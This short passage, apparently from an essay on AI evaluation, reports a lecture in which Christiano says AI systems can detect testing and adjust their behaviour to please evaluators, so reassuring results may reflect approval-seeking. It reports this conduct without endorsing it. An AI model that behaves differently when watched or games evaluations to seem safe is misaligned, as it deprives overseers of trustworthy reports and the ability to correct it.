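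A stronger model may also be harder to evaluate. In another of the lectures, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator appears to want. If so, some of the good results that reassure labs could come from approval-seeking.
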